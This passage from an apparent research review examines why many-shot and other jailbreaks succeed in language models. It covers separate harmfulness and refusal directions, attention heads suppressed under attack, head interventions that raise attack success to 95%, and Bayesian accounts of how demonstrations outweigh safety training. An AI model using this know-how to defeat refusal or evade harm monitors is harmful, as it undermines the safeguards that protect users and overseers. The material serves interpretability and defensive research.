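An axis fitted on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts could track either harm or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two using harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

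They read hidden states at two positions, the last token of the request itself and the last token of the whole prompt. Between the two come the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. For each position they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and of answered harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$, and scored every other request by which average it resembled more:

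$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

At the end of the request, harmful requests mostly scored as harmful even when the model answered them. After the closing markers, the harmful requests that the model answered scored like harmless ones, while harmless requests that it refused scored like harmful ones. The hidden state therefore mainly reflects harmfulness at the earlier position and whether the model will refuse at the later one. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59% in Llama-3-8B, and from 100% to 85% in Llama-2-7B.

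The difference between the averages at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2-7B, the cosine between them was only about 0.1. An intervention confirmed that the two directions have different effects. Zhao and colleagues followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The correct answer was "No". Pushing hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

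The table shows how many of the prompts that had jailbroken each model still scored as harmful at the end of the request.

| Jailbreak | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| String added by automatic search | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65% | 75% |
| Prompt template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

The score correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it did not simply label everything harmful. In most of these attacks, the model still represented the request as harmful but answered it. Persuasive rewording more often changed the harmfulness score, especially in Llama-2-7B. The attacks tested did not include many-shot prompts, and the dividing line at zero is a convention that may not be the best boundary for every model.

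The drift measurement therefore depends on the choice of token. The researchers read the last token of the prompt, which in the usual chat format comes after the closing markers. Zhao and colleagues point out that jailbreak prompts may resemble harmless ones at that position simply because the model accepts both.

JailbreakLens supports this interpretation, although it has no data on accumulating demonstrations. It applies the logit lens to the directions that probes learned from harmful and harmless prompts in Llama-2-7B. For the PCA-based probe, the harmless end of the direction produced words such as "Sure" and "yes", and the harmful end produced "cannot". These are words for agreeing and refusing, though the paper takes them as confirmation that the direction represents safety. A linear probe classified prompts slightly better, but its direction produced mostly meaningless words, so a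 direction can separate harmful from harmless prompts without corresponding to words of refusal.

In JailbreakLens, the attack most similar to a many-shot prompt wraps the request in a fixed fictional template. Probes classified the wrapped request as safe at every layer of Llama-2-7B, and the logit lens showed no refusal words in the layers examined.

### Three explanations of drift

The drift has at least three possible explanations, which have different consequences for safety.

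**The hidden states may no longer mark the target request as harmful** because the demonstrations have changed how the model represents it. Persuasive rewording seems to work this way at least sometimes. The hidden states could also mark the harm later, while the model is writing its answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) reports that in three models, the hidden states for jailbreak prompts often overlapped with those for harmless prompts at the end of the prompt, then moved towards the harmful region as the model wrote its answer. But by then the context includes the harmful answer, so this movement may reflect that text rather than delayed recognition that the request is harmful.

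**The demonstrations may lower the refusal score but leave the harmfulness score high.** This would fit an explanation in which the request still partly triggers refusal, but the examples of compliance outweigh it. The hidden states would also still contain information about harm that a monitor could use.

**A direction can stop measuring what it was fitted to measure after only a few demonstrations.** Lampinen and colleagues told Gemma to answer every question with the opposite of the truth and added two examples. This was enough to reverse both a factuality direction fitted without any preceding context and an ethics direction. The model's accuracy on basic science questions fell from 99% to 12%. The factuality direction had evidently tracked the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

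Work on deployed safety probes supports this explanation less directly. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did poorly on long ones. This was partly because the probes averaged scores across thousands of tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage. Probes that used the highest-scoring token instead did better, which suggests that individual hidden states in a long prompt can still contain a detectable sign of harm. The drift measurement reads a single token, so averaging can't affect it.

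Telling the three apart requires harmless target requests as well as harmful ones, because harmful demonstrations could raise the harmfulness score of any request that follows them. The gap between the two kinds of request after the same demonstrations is therefore more useful than either score alone. Suppose that without demonstrations, harmful requests average 6 on the harmfulness direction and harmless ones average 1, with the dividing line at 3.5. If the averages become 1.5 and 1 after 16 demonstrations, the gap has shrunk from 5 to 0.5. If they become 3 and −2, the gap is still 5, even though a probe with the old dividing line would classify both kinds as harmless.

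A gap can also shrink because the model now represents harm along a different direction. Researchers could check this by fitting a new probe on prompts that already contain demonstrations and testing it on new requests.

| Measurement after many demonstrations | Harm not registered | Harm registered, no refusal | Axes out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score at the end of the request | Falls for harmful requests, closing the gap | Stays high for harmful requests only | Shifts for both kinds of request, or stops separating them |
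| Refusal score after the closing markers | Falls | Falls | May fall even when the model refuses |
| New probe fitted on prompts with demonstrations | Can't separate harmful from harmless requests | Separates them, as the old probe does | Separates them where the old probe fails |

A new probe could also fail outside the conditions it was trained on. After finding the reversal, Lampinen and colleagues added prompts with the opposite-answer instruction to their training data and got a direction that held up under that instruction. That direction still reversed in the conversations about consciousness and spiritual powers. A probe fitted on one set of demonstrations would therefore need testing on others that differ in topic, layout and number.

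A simpler test would be to compare the harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answers after 32 demonstrations with those it refuses, since length and format would be nearly the same in both groups. If the answered requests lie further towards the harmless side at the last token, position on the axis tracks whether the model answers. If the two groups overlap there, most of the drift happens whether or not the attack succeeds.

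## Changing heads and directions to test causes

Activations drift as the number of demonstrations grows, but measuring the drift doesn't show which parts of the model produce the harmful answer. Finding those parts requires interventions, such as the series that Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) ran in *Overthinking the Truth* on models that had read demonstrations with wrong labels. Those demonstrations didn't show harmful compliance, so applying the results to jailbreaks requires further argument.

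### Where wrong labels take effect

Halawi and colleagues gave 11 language models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The labels were either all correct or consistently swapped, so that every positive sentence was labeled "negative" and vice versa. With 40 examples, the accuracy of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, was 28 percentage points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly chose the swapped label over the other wrong ones, so it was imitating the examples rather than making random errors.

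Applying the logit lens to GPT-J gave a prediction after each of its 28 layers. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations had correct or swapped labels. About halfway through the model, accuracy began to rise with correct labels and fall with swapped ones, and this split came at the same point on all but two datasets. Predictions taken after 16 layers were more accurate than the final ones on all but one dataset. The model seems to favor the right label at first, then switch to the demonstrated one.

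Zeroing parts of GPT-J's late layers showed that the attention heads, much more than the feedforward networks, lowered its accuracy with swapped labels. Zeroing all the late attention heads raised average accuracy from 37% to 48%, while zeroing the late feedforward networks raised it only to 38%. Zeroing the late heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy by about 4 points and did not improve the accuracy of GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models.

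### Induction heads

The heads that Halawi and colleagues suspected are a type of induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose the prompt so far is A B C A B. An earlier head, called a previous-token head, writes information about each token into the position after it, so the hidden state at C records that B came just before. At the second B, the induction head attends to C because of that record and makes C more likely to come next. Barez and colleagues note that the induction head can't do this alone, and that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models.

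*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. There is good causal evidence for this in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers zeroed all the induction heads in three models that were learning invented token sequences from the prompt. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

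A false induction head, in Halawi and colleagues' terms, finds earlier examples of the same class as the current input and copies their wrong labels. To find such heads, they scored each one by where it reads from the final input $x$:

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{same class}} a(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{other class}} a(x, y_i)$$

Here $a(x, y_i)$ is the attention weight on the label of example $i$, and $L$ is the number of possible labels. With three labels, a head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of same-class examples and a total of 0.2 on the labels of other examples scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that puts 0.3 on the labels of each class scores 0.

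The researchers picked the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on a toy task and zeroed them on 14 real datasets. This closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and swapped labels on average, with little loss when the labels were correct. Zeroing five random heads barely helped. On the toy task, the chosen heads also raised the swapped label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for random sets of five averaged about zero. Zeroing all of GPT-J's nearly 200 late heads closes about 40% of the gap between its average scores, so these five seem to account for most of the late heads' effect.

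Most of the gap remained, however. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they may have missed some components, or that zeroing a head may have put the model into an abnormal state. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) supports the first suggestion by identifying two more groups of heads involved in handling false demonstrations. It also warns that removing false induction heads could damage useful abilities, because similar heads help with tasks such as ciphers and arithmetic in base 8. Removing the five heads also had a smaller effect when the examples were less consistent, closing about 15% of the gap when only half the labels were wrong.

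Calling a few heads "the" induction heads also exaggerates how concentrated copying is. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which a model's ability to copy declined almost steadily as they removed heads, starting with the weakest copiers, which suggests that nearly all heads copy a little.

Removing a head can also change which answer a model favours without destroying its ability to choose. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, gave Llama-7B and GPT-J examples with two meaningless labels, "foo" and "bar". In each model they found six heads that favoured "foo" and six that favoured "bar". Zeroing the six that favoured the correct label cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The models could still choose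 a label, but the heads favouring the wrong one now prevailed. When "bar" was correct, zeroing the "foo" heads raised Llama's accuracy from 89% to 99%. A head intervention that changes whether a model refuses could similarly work by shifting the balance between refusal and compliance.

### From wrong labels to harmful compliance

Dai and Patel cite Halawi and colleagues' work as evidence that imitation of harmful context is more than superficial. They also point out that research on the mechanisms of in-context learning mostly studies generic tasks. Three differences limit what we can infer about many-shot jailbreaks from the wrong-label result.

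The most important difference is that a wrong label appears word for word in the prompt, whereas the answer to a new harmful request doesn't. Heads could copy the way the demonstrated answers begin, and the model might then continue from a compliant opening. But copying an opening isn't enough to make the model comply, because in Dai and Patel's tests Llama-3.1-8B usually copied a neutral opening even when it refused.

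The examples in the two settings also have to override different behavior. Halawi and colleagues mostly tested models without chat training, and the middle layers' correct predictions depended on what the models had learned about the labels' meanings. When the researchers renamed "Positive" and "Negative" as "A" and "B", predictions from the middle layers were no better than chance. In a many-shot jailbreak, the examples compete with a trained tendency to refuse, which may involve other components.

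Demonstrated compliance may also act at a different stage of processing than wrong labels do. If it worked like a wrong label, the logit lens would show refusal in the middle layers, then compliance near the end. Nobody seems to have published this test on a long run of harmful demonstrations. The best head-level study of jailbreaks found the largest suppression in the early layers, far from the false induction heads.

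### Tracing refusal back to individual heads

That study is by Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They asked which heads supply the refusal signal in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, and what happens to those heads when an attack succeeds. Their method rests on a simple identity. For a head that transforms an input $x$ with the matrix $W_V W_O$,

$$(x\,W_V W_O)\cdot r = x \cdot \big(r\,(W_V W_O)^{\top}\big)$$

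The left side is how far the head's output lies along the refusal direction $r$. The right side gives the same number from the head's input, using a transformed direction. The researchers can therefore carry the direction backwards through the model:

1. They find the refusal direction in a middle layer with the usual difference of means.
2. For each head in that layer, they compute the input direction that would produce refusal in its output.
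3. They add up these input directions, use the total as the refusal direction for the layer below, and repeat down to the first layer.
4. For each prompt, they measure how far each head's output, at the end of the instruction, lies along that head's own direction.

As published, this procedure leaves out the residual connection, which carries each hidden state upwards unchanged. An early head can write directly along the refusal direction, and the residual connection can carry that contribution to the middle layers, but the tracing doesn't count it. The procedure also omits feedforward networks and any heads above the chosen layer. The scores can therefore help identify heads worth investigating, but they don't fully account for each head's contribution.

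Yin and colleagues collected scores for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful attack versions of those same harmful requests. Few attacks succeeded, and about 10,000 attempts yielded 176 usable pairs for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

They sorted the heads by how much the distributions of scores overlap:

$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(s),\, p_2(s)\big)\,ds$$

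Overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. The cut-off was 0.5, which for two bell curves of equal width means averages about 1.35 standard deviations apart. A head qualified only if its scores for harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. It then counted as steady if its scores for refused requests and successful attacks overlapped by more than 0.5. Otherwise, it counted as suppressed if its average score was lower for successful attacks and strengthened if it was higher.

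| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads analysed | 416 | 480 |
| Steady under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Suppressed | 21 | 20 |
| Strengthened | 17 | 19 |

In both models, the suppressed heads were mostly in the first few layers and the strengthened heads were mostly in the middle layers. The largest group of harm-sensitive heads was neither suppressed nor strengthened.

The counts depend heavily on the cut-off. In Llama-3-8B, a cut-off of 0.4 gives 7 suppressed and 8 strengthened heads, while 0.6 gives 45 and 51. At 0.9, nearly every head is in one of the two groups, with 207 in each. An attack prompt differs from a plain request in length, layout and wording, so it changes almost every head's score, and about as many rise as fall. The interesting claim is about the heads that change most, and only intervening on those heads can show whether they matter.

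### Dividing a head's score among tokens

Yin and colleagues also measured which part of the prompt changed each head. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, so its standardised score can be divided the same way:

$$z_k = a_k\,\frac{v_k\cdot r_v - \mu_B}{\sigma_B}, \qquad z = \sum_k z_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$, $v_k$ is the value vector the head copies from it, and $r_v$ is the head's own refusal direction. The head's scores on harmless prompts have mean $\mu_B$ and standard deviation $\sigma_B$. The terms add up to the full score because the attention weights sum to 1.

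The tokens of the harmful request contributed little in either kind of head, with medians within 0.15 of zero. The attack text had a much larger effect, with median contributions of about −1.5 standard deviations in suppressed heads and +1.5 in strengthened ones. Yin and colleagues conclude that the attack text selectively suppresses some heads without erasing the representation of harm.

A small example shows why the negative figure needs care. Suppose $\mu_B$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_B$ is 0.1. The head puts 10% of its attention on the request, where $v_k\cdot r_v$ is 0.5, and 90% on the attack text, where it is 0.05. The contributions are

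$$0.1\times\frac{0.5-0.2}{0.1}=0.3, \qquad 0.9\times\frac{0.05-0.2}{0.1}=-1.35$$

The attack text counts as strongly negative because its value vectors, though they point slightly towards refusal, support it less than harmless text usually does. The request would score 3 if it had all the attention, but it contributes only 0.3 because it has lost most of that attention. The small contributions that Yin and colleagues measured for request tokens could therefore partly reflect lost attention. This effect could be much larger in a many-shot prompt, where the request is a tiny share of the text.

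### Pushing on the suppressed heads

To test causation, Yin and colleagues pushed the outputs of the suppressed heads away from refusal on harmful requests that the models normally refuse. Changing eight heads raised the attack success rate from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3-8B and 81.6% in Llama-2-7B. Changing random heads gave rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%, even though these controls used more heads (21 and 20, respectively). This is strong evidence that the chosen heads can control refusal in these two models.

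However, the researchers imposed this change themselves, and it may have been stronger than the change a real attack causes in the same heads. Setting each head to the value it takes during a successful attack would imitate an attack more closely. The random heads used as a control should also come from the same layers as the suppressed heads, because changes in early layers pass through more of the model.

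The concentration in so few heads may not hold for larger models. In Llama-3-70B, intervening on eight suppressed heads raised the success rate only from 6% to about 7%, and reaching 95% took about 40 heads. Yin and colleagues had only 40 usable pairs for that model and call the results preliminary. Training might also spread refusal across more heads. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) describes a training method designed to do this and reports that it made models more resistant to several mainstream jailbreaks.

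A head that affects refusal may also affect other behavior. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) also found that disabling refusal heads raised attack success, but that many of these heads were among those linked to false statements. Yin and colleagues report that answers stayed coherent after their intervention, but they did not run a full set of capability tests.

### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

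The experiment shows that suppressing these heads is sufficient for compliance, but not that an attack would fail if the heads kept working normally. Yin and colleagues state this limit clearly and do not claim that real attacks work only this way.

There is some evidence that they don't. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues), which builds on the JailbreakLens study, identified one late head in Llama-2-7B that contributes most to refusal and another that contributes most to an affirmative reply. The table shows each head's activity under different attacks, where 1 is the refusal head's normal level for harmful requests or the affirmation head's normal level for safe ones.

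| Prompt | Refusal head | Affirmation head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| String added by automatic search | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Request rewritten by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Prompt evolved by automatic search | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Fictional template | 0.10 | 1.00 |

He and colleagues' figures show that the added string and the rewritten request left the refusal head at full strength and strengthened the affirmation head, while the evolved prompt partly suppressed the refusal head and hardly changed the affirmation head. These results don't support their conclusion that every attack suppresses the refusal signal and strengthens the affirmative one. However, they don't make clear whether the averages include only successful attacks, and their late heads lie outside the range that Yin and colleagues analysed.

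These differences matter because Yin and colleagues pooled the same three types of attack with many-shot prompts. They do not report how many of the 176 and 378 pairs were many-shot, and Llama-2-7B's context window of about 4,000 tokens leaves little room for long demonstrations. The pooled result therefore does not establish that many-shot prompts suppress the same heads as the other attacks.

Most of the 10,000 attempts failed, and those failures would make a useful comparison. If the same heads are just as suppressed when the model refuses, their suppression can't explain why other attempts succeed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found this problem with attention, since text wrapped around a harmful request drew attention away from the request to about the same degree whether or not the model complied.

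The same study also tested interventions in the opposite direction. Completely removing selected heads made the model comply with fewer harmful requests, while mostly preserving its answers to harmless ones. If removal is a fair test, those heads were apparently necessary for some of the attacks to succeed. Partly scaling the same heads up or down had weak and inconsistent effects, so finding no effect from a small intervention is poor evidence that a head doesn't matter.

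To test whether a many-shot attack depends on suppressing certain heads, researchers can restore those heads during a successful attack by patching in their activations from a control context. If refusal returns, the attack depended on the suppression. *Jailbreak Defense in LLM via Attention Head Analysis and Selective Intervention* (Arai, Shibahara and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea for defence. It compares the states of heads on a refused prompt and on a successful jailbreak variant of that prompt, then interpolates between them.

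The refusal direction needs the same kind of test. Arditi and colleagues showed that removing it from hidden states stops models refusing ordinary harmful requests. The direction is therefore necessary for refusal, but a many-shot prompt could leave it active and produce compliance by strengthening the compliant answer instead. Researchers could test this by adding demonstrations while holding the projection onto the refusal direction at its no-demonstration level. If compliance still rose as usual, a drop in the projection would not be the cause. If the model kept refusing, the drop might be necessary for the jailbreak, provided the model still answered harmless requests under the same intervention. Otherwise, the intervention might simply be forcing refusals.

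### What the strengthened heads respond to

Yin and colleagues interpret the strengthened heads as a sign that the model still represents harm after a successful attack, and they built a detector that uses such persistent signals. To test the heads' role, they suppressed these heads during attacks. The average size of activity in the middle layers fell by 14% in Llama-3-8B and 18% in Llama-2-7B. They do not report a random-head control for this experiment or whether suppressing the heads changed the models' answers.

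The attack itself had reduced that activity more than the intervention did. Middle-layer activity under attack was already 28% lower than for the plain harmful request in Llama-3-8B and 44% lower in Llama-2-7B, though it remained substantial. The measure also ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal counts as much as one that pushes equally strongly towards it.

The strengthened heads responded mainly to the attack text, not to the request, which also makes their activity hard to interpret in many-shot prompts. An automatically generated string may contain nothing harmful, but a many-shot attack consists of harmful demonstrations. Strong activity could therefore be a response to those demonstrations, even if the model no longer represents the target request as harmful.

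The earlier comparison between harmful and harmless target requests would also separate these possibilities. If a strengthened head scores as high for a harmless request as for a harmful one after the same demonstrations, it is responding to the demonstrations. The token formula can support this test but can't replace it, because by the last position some request tokens may already carry information from the demonstrations.

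### How a harm signal can persist while the hidden state drifts

The persistence of these signals seems to conflict with the drift away from refusal that *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* reports. But a hidden state is a sum, and its total can fall while some of its terms grow. Here are invented contributions from four heads along the refusal direction:

| Head | Request alone | Same request after demonstrations |
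|---|---|---|
| Early head A | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Early head B | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Middle head C | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Middle head D | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Average size, ignoring sign | 1.25 | 1.0 |

If the dividing line between refusing and answering is 3, the hidden state has crossed to the harmless side. But head C is twice as active as in the refused request and head D three times as active, so a monitor that read only those heads would measure a stronger signal. The average size of the contributions falls by 20%, while their sum falls by 80%. A moderate drop in unsigned activity, like the one Yin and colleagues measured, can therefore accompany a large movement of the hidden state.

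The two findings come from different prompts and mostly different models, so this shows only that both can be true. The drift study also used axes that may not match the refusal direction, and feedforward networks add terms that the table leaves out. A direct test would be to record every head's contribution for the same requests after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations. If the explanation is right, the early heads' contributions should fall by more than the middle heads' contributions rise. If all the contributions shrink together instead, many-shot prompts weaken the harm signal itself, and the persistence that Yin and colleagues found applies to other kinds of attack.

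## Theories of how examples outweigh safety training

Experiments on attention heads can show which parts of a model push it towards answering a harmful request, but they don't explain why a series of demonstrations strengthens that push. There are two main theories: the belief account, in which the model uses the demonstrations as evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking, and the training account, in which reading the demonstrations has much the same effect as briefly training the model on them.

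### Demonstrations as evidence

The belief account grew out of a general theory of in-context learning. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with first describing in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). A long document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model trained to predict text does better if it identifies the kind of document early. Xie and colleagues argue that a model given a prompt full of examples likewise infers a hidden concept that the examples share.

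In a many-shot jailbreak, the hidden concept would be the assistant's character. Ackerman and Panickssery describe the demonstrations as examples of the "assistant" persona showing jailbroken behaviour. Safety training gives the model a strong initial expectation that the assistant refuses harmful requests. An assistant that complies is much more likely to give a harmful answer than one that refuses, so every demonstration weakens that expectation.

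Write $c$ for an assistant that complies with harmful requests, $c'$ for one that doesn't, and $x$ for the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the assistant complies. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, before any demonstrations, and the second is the evidence from the demonstrations.

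If every demonstration supplied the same amount of evidence, the second term would grow in proportion to their number, $N$. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, make it grow more slowly, to match the power law in behaviour. They assume that the $n$th demonstration contributes an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and add up the contributions:

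$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A\,n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Their formula also covers steering, an intervention that adds a direction to the model's hidden states. Suppose the model's belief can be read from a hidden state $h$ with a dot product, $w\cdot h$. Adding $m$ times a direction $d$ changes that reading by $m\,(w\cdot d)$, whatever the prompt says. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change to the prior. The complete formula is

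$$\log\text{-odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $b$ is the model's own prior, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is the effect of one unit of it. The tipping point $N^*$ is the number of demonstrations at which the log-odds reach 0 and both kinds of assistant are equally likely:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Suppose $b$ is −6, $\gamma$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, with no steering. These values are invented.

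| Demonstrations | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | 4.7% |
| 16 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 9 | 3 | 95% |
| 64 | 12 | 6 | 99.8% |

Each additional demonstration adds less evidence than the last, yet the probability jumps from under 5% to 95% between 4 and 36 demonstrations. Steering that lowers the log-odds by 3 moves the tipping point from 16 to 36 demonstrations, and safety training that lowers the prior from −6 to −12 moves it to 64. Training that changes only the prior can therefore delay the tipping point but not remove it. This agrees with the finding that safety training raised the power law's intercept but did not change its slope. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, however, did flatten the curve. In this formula, it must have reduced $\gamma$, so that each demonstration counted for less.

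### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on yes-or-no questions about personality, not on harmful requests. Three sets of questions covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two covered nihilistic beliefs. The answer matching the target personality was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the rest, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating one word. They averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random prompts for each combination of 25 demonstration counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths. They then fitted the formula's four constants to these 725 averages, separately for each model and set.

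To check the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values averaged 0.98 for probabilities and was 0.97 for tipping points. Two other models of similar size had tipping-point correlations of 0.91 and 0.97. Llama-3.1-70B needed fewer demonstrations than the smaller models, but the formula fitted it equally well.

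This check is easier to pass than it sounds. The data used for the fit still included every number of demonstrations and, in most cases, steering strengths on either side of those left out. The check therefore tested whether the formula could fill gaps, not whether it could predict results for longer prompts. Many of the averages were also close to 1, and most S-shaped curves with the right turning point would correlate well with such data. Bigelow and colleagues present the tipping point as a concrete prediction about many-shot jailbreaking, but a model that answers "Yes" to a statement about manipulating people does not have to overcome a trained refusal or write a harmful answer.

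Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came closer to the real attack by including a many-shot set built from harmful requests. In their version, evidence grows in direct proportion to the number of demonstrations:

$$\log\text{-odds} = \log\frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K\,n\,\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}$$

Here $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors for the demonstrated pattern and the alternative, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities of a demonstration under each, and $K$ is the learning efficiency. Arora and colleagues fitted this equation to seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using reasoning, personality and harmful-request data. The average error was 16.3% of the mean measured probability, compared with 16.0% for an ordinary logistic curve and 16.8% for a power law. They conclude that the Bayesian interpretation is compatible with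 the behaviour, but say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction training. Training lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but the belief still approached certainty as demonstrations accumulated. In small models that they trained themselves, modest supervised fine-tuning also changed mainly the prior, while direct preference optimisation changed the probabilities under each pattern too. Safety training therefore seems able to change more than the prior.

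### Other routes to the same curve

A good fit to the formula doesn't show that the model holds a belief about the assistant, because competition between refusal and compliance would give the same formula. The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the difference between two logits, and each logit is a sum of contributions from attention heads and feedforward networks. If demonstrations strengthen some contributions and steering strengthens others, the effects can add in log-odds even if nothing in the model represents an assistant's character.

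Some of the steering results also fit the belief account poorly. Very strong steering pushed answers towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", even after many demonstrations. In one small model, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues also computed the steering direction from prompts that already contained demonstrations. Adding a single demonstration made the direction much less similar to the original, and the new directions had weaker effects at equal vector length. This is a problem for the formula, which assumes one fixed direction for the belief, and for measurements of activation drift that use axes fitted on single prompts.

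Copying is another possible source of the curve. Anil and colleagues studied a simplified mathematical model of induction heads and found two mechanisms that produce power laws like the measured ones. They left tests of these mechanisms in real models to later work.

A simpler calculation, which is not theirs, shows how little a power law needs. Suppose one head gives equal attention to each of $N$ demonstrated answers, and the rest of the prompt gets as much attention as $k$ answers would. If the chance of copying the demonstrated behaviour equals the demonstrations' share of attention, then

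$$p = \frac{N}{N+k}, \qquad \text{NLL} = \log\left(1+\frac{k}{N}\right) \approx \frac{k}{N} \text{ for large } N$$

This is a power law with exponent 1 and a tipping point at $N = k$. The demonstrations dominate because they draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, and the head does not infer who is speaking.

The copying and belief calculations can have the same tipping point but give different results beyond it. With $k$ at 16, the copying calculation gives a compliance probability of 80% after 64 demonstrations, an NLL of 0.22. The belief example above also tips at 16, but after 64 demonstrations it gives 99.8%, an NLL of 0.0025. When NLL is plotted against the number of demonstrations on logarithmic axes, the copying curve approaches a straight line, while the belief curve keeps getting steeper. Anil and colleagues found straight lines with enough demonstrations, which favours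 the copying form. Bigelow and colleagues assume that evidence adds up according to a power law, but their final formula does not give a power law for the NLL of the next answer. They fitted and compared probabilities, and the difference between 99% and 99.9% is barely visible on that scale.

### Reading as a small training update

The training account starts from an exact piece of algebra. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that a transformer layer reading a token with some context gives the same output as a layer with slightly different weights reading the token without it. Write $A(x)$ for the attention output at token $x$ without the context $C$, $A(C,x)$ for the output with it, and $W$ for the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Leaving out the residual connection, the argument has four steps:

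1. Take the difference that the context makes, $\delta = A(C,x) - A(x)$.
2. With the context present, the feedforward network begins by computing $W A(C,x)$, which equals $W A(x) + W\delta$.
3. To get the same result without the context, find a matrix $M$ for which $(W+M)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$. This requires $M A(x) = W\delta$.
4. Many matrices satisfy this. The one with the smallest entries overall (the smallest sum of squares) is

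$$M = \frac{(W\delta)\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^2}$$

For example, let $W$ leave the first entry of a vector alone and double the second. If $A(x)$ is (2, 1) and $A(C,x)$ is (1, 3), then $\delta$ is (−1, 2) and $W\delta$ is (−1, 4). The squared length of $A(x)$ is 5, so

$$M = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1\\ 8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Without the context, the original weights turn (2, 1) into (2, 2). The changed weights turn it into (1, 6), which is exactly what the original weights produce with the context. $M$ is a rank-one matrix, so its output depends on only one direction in its input. It adds nothing for a different token whose $A(x')$ is (1, −2), because that vector is at right angles to (2, 1).

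In a real transformer, the residual connection also carries $\delta$ past the feedforward network, so the layer needs an added vector as well as the change in weights. Dherin and colleagues compare this vector to a task vector. They cite Hendel and colleagues, who took a vector from a prompt with examples and found that adding it made a model perform the demonstrated task on new inputs without the examples. Steering also adds a vector to hidden states, so the two accounts overlap here.

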